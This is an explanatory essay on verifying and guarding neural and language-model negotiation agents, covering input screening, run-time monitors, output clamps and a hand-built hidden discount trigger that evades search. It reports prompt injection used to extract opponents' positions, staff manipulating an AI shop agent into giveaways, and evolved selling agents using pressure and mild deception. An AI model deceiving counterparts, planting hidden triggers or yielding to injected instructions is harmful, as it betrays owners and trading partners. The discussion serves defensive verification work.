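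Akinwande and colleagues tested the generator on held-out images from aircraft taxiing and emergency braking, and it reproduced them more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. With colour images, their verification procedure gave a conclusive result for over 80% of the braking system's state space, a case for which nobody had previously reported any result. They also cite evidence that failures found in such models occur in real systems. That evidence is a reason to take the counterexamples seriously, but it doesn't show that the model includes every condition the vehicle will meet.

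Named variables would make some gaps easy for a negotiator to spot. If the documentation describes z3 as "change in the buyer's offer, from −$10 to +$10", anyone who knows the marketplace can object that buyers there may lower an offer by $50. They couldn't spot that gap if z3 were described only as noise between 0 and 1. But names don't help when no variable represents a kind of behaviour. For example, the earlier generator with a constant raise per round could not produce a buyer who offers $30, then $60, then $30 again, however wide its latent ranges.

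## Can a violation on a meaningless input be ignored, or the input screened out?

When a verifier checks the whole box, it finds that the made-up seller asks $20 after a buyer offers $100 and then drops to $0 at the deadline. This negotiation can't happen on the site that rejects lower offers, and an engineer there has good reasons to set the result aside. Retraining the network to behave well on this input takes effort and may make it bargain worse elsewhere, and no honest buyer would notice the difference. Cordeiro and colleagues also argue that specifications should cover only the inputs a network will receive in operation.

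But suppose a wholesale buyer has agreed to pay $50 each for a hundred chairs because the owner promised that the agent would never sell one for less than $40. The buyer wants to know whether anyone can make the network ask $20, even with an input that doesn't describe a real negotiation. The owner might want to sell a few chairs cheaply to a friend, and a third party might want to buy some at that price.

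### Who could send it?

The answer depends on what lies between the sender and the network.

| Sender | Can they deliver (1, 1, 0)? |
|---|---|
| A buyer on the site that rejects lower offers | No, the site blocks the second offer |
| A buyer on the site that allows lower offers | No, this seller would already have accepted the $100 |
| A buyer whose software sends numbers straight to the network | Yes |
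| Anyone who can restart the seller's software with a made-up history | Yes |

The engineer can dismiss the violation if nobody can send the input to the network, which puts it outside the input set D. It isn't enough for the input to be meaningless. An offer of −$40 means nothing, but if the site doesn't check the range, a buyer can send it and the network will respond with a price.

An outsider can also check the claim that nobody can deliver the input, by reading the site's code and finding out who has access to the seller's software. But the claim may stop being true after the proof is finished. If the site adds an interface for buyers' programs next year, buyers could use violations that the engineer had rightly dismissed.

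### Violations that a search doesn't find

As a compromise, the owner might offer the wholesale buyer a proof over X and a thorough search outside X that found no violations. The search is weak evidence, because someone can build a network with violations that a search will miss.

Suppose the policy receives all 20 of the buyer's offers. Its developer picks a secret sequence of prices s1, …, s20 that includes one lowered offer, and subtracts this term from the ask:

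max(0, 0.5 − 50(|b1 − s1| + … + |b20 − s20|)).

A few dozen ReLUs can compute this term. It gives a buyer who makes exactly the secret offers $50 off, and it is zero if the offers differ from the secret ones by $1 or more in total. A random search of the box would find the discount about once in 2 × 10⁵² tries. Following the slope doesn't help either, because the term is flat everywhere else. A verifier that covers only rising offers will correctly report that the property holds, because the secret sequence contains a lowered offer and is outside X.

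Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, produced something similar by training. They chose random points near the data points of small classifiers and trained the networks to mislabel them by a slim margin, while correctly labeling every other nearby point that an attack program had recently found. They then attacked each network from 1,000 random starting points, taking 5,000 steps from each, and ran a second collection of attacks. In 26 networks, the attacks missed 206 of the planted points. Verifiers with 100 seconds per problem also found few of them.

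Zhou and colleagues wanted to test verifiers, so they placed their points inside X, the set that the verifier examines. A correct verifier may fail to find such a point, but it won't report a proof. If the point is outside X, a correct verifier can still report a proof, because it checks only X.

The result only partly applies to networks that output prices. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured it, changing each input number by less than 0.001 on average was enough to restore the right label. They also found that a larger margin of error made the planted points easier for attacks to find. A network that decides whether to accept an offer can be wrong by a slim margin and still sell the goods for almost nothing, whereas a slim margin for a network that outputs a price might be a fraction of a cent. The hand-built discount shows that a large price drop can also be hidden,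 but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one by accident.

Three established verifiers also produced false proofs on the benchmark, reporting that some of the networks were correct despite the planted errors. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, relied on the same software library, which miscalculated one kind of averaging layer, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The developers have since fixed that bug.

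### Messages that no ordinary negotiator would send

People have already found odd inputs that work against language-model negotiators. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection to make opposing agents disclose their bargaining positions. The opposing agents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, but only after making the deal. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

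Newer models resist manipulation better, though not reliably. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of its Claude model in charge of a small shop in its offices. In the first phase, according to Anthropic, employees talked the agent into giving them many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the agent handled good-faith business much better, but staff who set out to trick it still succeeded. For example, it accepted without evidence one employee's claim about how a whole part of the company had voted.

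A message's tone may matter as well as its content. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested buying agents against sellers with different personalities. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning captured 44% of the available surplus in its deals with a neutral seller, 42% with a begging one and 14% with an insulting one. The insults may not be the whole cause, since an aggressive seller may also concede less.

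*EvoEmo* (2025) describes selling agents that an evolutionary program selected only for their payoff. The agents came to use psychological pressure and mild deception. Because nothing penalised these tactics, the program found them easily. An owner therefore can't assume that strange messages will arrive only if someone has a reason to write them.

On the other hand, the outcome of an ordinary appeal may depend far more on the recipient than on the sender. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent asked another for money. The recipient had $100 and instructions to keep as much as it reasonably could. It gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%. The recipient's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and the sender's identity explained 2%. After removing the most extreme agents,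 they found that these figures were 22% and 4%.

Sadab and colleagues conclude that choosing and training the agent that holds the resource is a better defence than concentrating on the messages it receives. But the agents asking for money had instructions not to threaten or deceive, and none searched for a weakness in a particular opponent. A rare message that defeats a normally stubborn agent would hardly affect these averages.

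### Screening typed offers

An owner who can't remove a violation can keep the input that causes it away from the network. For the seller, let X be the part of the box where b1 ≤ b2. A short program computes

g(x) = f(x) if x is in X, and 0.9 otherwise.

The verifier has proved that f(x) ≥ 0.4 on X, and the fixed ask of 0.9 is also above the floor. The screened seller therefore never asks less than $40 on any input, so the owner doesn't need to know D. Checking whether an input is in X takes five comparisons (0 ≤ t, t ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b1, b1 ≤ b2 and b2 ≤ 1), and the check is exact.

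On the site that allows lower offers, screening also blocks some offers that the network would have handled safely. The buyer who drops from $51 to $1 now gets an ask of $90 instead of $35, as intended, but a buyer who drops from $45 to $44 also gets $90. Half of all permitted pairs of offers fall outside X, and the policy would not bargain in any of those situations. The owner can widen X to include every drop of up to a third of the price range, where the lowest ask is exactly 0.4. The screen then blocks 22% of permitted pairs. The proof still doesn't cover the network's behavior on those pairs, but the network no longer sets the price for them.

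The site must also permit the fixed action. If sellers may not raise their ask, the program can't ask $90 in round 20 after asking $52 in round 19. It could instead repeat its previous ask, which is safe because every earlier ask was at least $40. In the first round, when there is no earlier ask, it can ask $90.

The check also has to handle rounding in a way that is consistent with the proof. On the site where buyers must repeat their offer or raise it by at least $5, a raise from $30 to $35 is allowed. But in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.35 − 0.30 comes out as 0.04999999999999999, so a program that tests whether the scaled raise is at least 0.05 would reject it. Testing the prices in whole cents avoids this. The scaled numbers that reach the network are still slightly outside the set b2 ≥ b1 + 0.05, so the owner should use the verifier to prove the property on a slightly larger set.

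### Screening when the check is learned

If buyers write their offers according to a grammar, a parser can check them exactly. Free text and camera images need another approach. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), by Cheng and colleagues, describes one for an Audi-developed network that reads camera images and outputs the next point a car should drive to. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

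Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, so Cheng and colleagues use images that people have labelled to train a small extra network, the characterizer. It learns to recognize such bends from the values in one of the main network's last layers. The verifier then looks for values in that layer for which the characterizer detects a right-hand bend and the main network steers far left, without processing the pixels or the earlier layers.

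The verifier still needs limits on the values in that layer. Limits that hold for every possible image would bring back unrealistic counterexamples, such as images without texture, so Cheng and colleagues record each unit's smallest and largest values on the training data. Sometimes they also record the range of the difference between neighbouring units. These limits define a polytope S.

The proof is assume-guarantee, meaning that its result holds under an assumption, here that every image the car encounters produces values inside S. Training data can't establish this assumption, so a run-time monitor computes the values for each new image and warns if they fall outside S.

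With data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved the requirement about steering far left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes, the characterizer did hardly better than chance, probably because the last layers had discarded information unnecessary for the main network's task.

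The same monitor would work for the made-up seller if it checked the clock and the drop in the buyer's offer instead of the late-layer values. If the largest recorded drop is $10, the lowest ask over S is again $47. The buyer who goes from $51 to $1 falls outside S and triggers the monitor. A warning would come too late if the site had already posted an ask of $35, so the monitor should block the ask and repeat the previous one. The seller then stays at or above its floor for every input.

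This also works for a network that turns a message directly into an ask. The monitor only compares numbers with limits, so it makes no mistakes about whether the values lie in S, even if nobody can describe in words which messages pass. Learning affects only how many harmless messages it blocks. A learned classifier that decides which messages to admit also works, provided the verifier includes the classifier in its query and proves the property for everything the classifier accepts.

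A classifier's mistakes weaken the guarantee when the requirement depends on what the input means. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it, Cheng and colleagues can claim their result only with probability 1 − γ. A seller that must never treat a refusal as an acceptance has the same problem with every refusal its classifier misses. For a car, γ depends on roads and weather, but a buyer can choose wording that the classifier misses and use it every time.

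Using one language model to supervise another adds the risk that both make the same mistake. In the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic added a "CEO" agent whose approval was needed for financial decisions. It refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

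### Why not just correct the output?

A program that everyone trusts to check the inputs could check the output instead. Let it replace any ask below the floor with the floor:

h(x) = max(0.4, f(x)).

Clamping keeps the output at 0.4 or above for any x, and the same limit applies to the offers that the seller accepts. The owner needs no input set, generator or verifier, and neither a secret sequence of offers nor a bug in a verifier can break the guarantee.

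Something close to this already exists for freight brokers, who negotiate with carriers over the price of moving a load. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a system in which a fixed formula with a cap sets every price, and an optional language model only puts it into words. Since the formula never processes the carriers' messages, an instruction hidden in one can't change the price. In simulated negotiations, the formula saved brokers 69% of the available price range in the deals it made, compared with 64% for a language model that set its own prices. It reached agreement slightly less often (64% against 70%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

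Liu, Chen and colleagues used a wrapper only for the seller. The environment intercepted any seller response below cost, so no deal could break the seller's limit. The buyers had only instructions and, in one case, training to keep them within budget. Depending on the model, they exceeded it in 0 to 25% of negotiations. The models with no violations had 512 test runs each, so their true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, assuming the runs were independent.

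The objection holds for a single price in a typed field if the wrapper knows the right floor and everyone concerned trusts the wrapper. A proof about the network then adds nothing to the guarantee. The same is true of any requirement that a program can check from the output alone, as long as the program has an acceptable output to substitute.

Verifying the network can still be worthwhile for other reasons. On the site that allows lower offers, a buyer who has learned the trick can drop from $51 to $1 and get the clamped seller to ask $40, when the lowest ask at the deadline would otherwise be $50. The owner could raise the clamp to $50, but would first have to discover the weakness, which a verifier can help with. A clamp also can't show that a higher offer never leads to a lower ask, because checking this means comparing two negotiations and the wrapper has access only to the one that takes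 place.

Two rules about the output can also conflict. Nguyen and colleagues want the broker never to exceed its target price and never to withdraw an offer. If the target falls below an offer the broker has already made, it can't follow both rules, and under their formula the offer stands. This happened in 3.2% of negotiations in their main test, and only 30% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65% overall.

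### Terms in words, and several terms at once

Suppose the typed price is $45 and the message says, "I'll refund you $10 after delivery." The clamp applies only to the $45, so it lets the offer through, although the seller will end up with $35. In the *TERMS-Bench* simulator, code fixes the price and a language model writes the message. The model is instructed to repeat the exact price and introduce no new information, which makes such a promise less likely but doesn't rule it out.

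Clamping the price is enough again if the owner makes only the typed fields binding or uses fixed templates for the messages, as Nguyen and colleagues did in one of their tests. If free text can bind the owner, clamping the price isn't enough, but proving a property of the network is no easier. The verifier would need a formal definition of the replies that promise a refund, and anyone with a computable definition could build it into the wrapper.

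When a deal covers several issues, the wrapper has to value the whole package. Suppose the $40 floor is for a chair that the buyer collects, and delivery costs the seller $15. An offer of $45 including delivery passes a clamp on the price but is worth only $30 to the seller. A better wrapper would subtract the delivery cost first and raise the price to $55. This works if the owner can value every term in advance. Nguyen and colleagues negotiate only the rate, and leave pickup times, detention and payment terms to future work.

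Anthropic's shop shows what can happen when a control covers only some of the terms. After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But the agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue altogether.

A wrapper that values every package correctly still only excludes the unacceptable ones. Cosentino and colleagues found that when language-model agents bargained over several attributes, their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and not on how much each attribute was worth to them. Such an agent could stay above its floor in every deal and still make poor trades.

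### A counterpart who sees only the weights

The wholesale buyer may be able to inspect the network's weights but not the software around it. A screen or clamp on the owner's server then gives the buyer little reassurance, because the owner could switch it off. The buyer has to assume that someone can send any input, including (1, 1, 0), where the original seller commits a violation.

For a single price, however, the owner can move the clamp into the network. The formula

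max(0.4, y) = 0.4 + max(0, y − 0.4)

is just one more ReLU after the old output y. Since max(0, ·) is never negative, plain intervals prove the floor for every input in one step, and anyone with the weights can repeat the proof. This would also disarm the developer's secret discount.

The wholesale buyer still has to trust that the owner runs the published network and that no later program changes its output. The buyer can't confirm either by inspecting the weights. If the owner can't alter the network, or if the requirement compares several negotiations, the buyer needs a proof that covers every input the original network can receive.

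Retraining can also remove the protection unless the owner keeps the final layer fixed, so the buyer should check each new version. After Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned one model on persuasive conversations that were not designed to weaken it, the share of its money it gave away rose from 12% to 84%.
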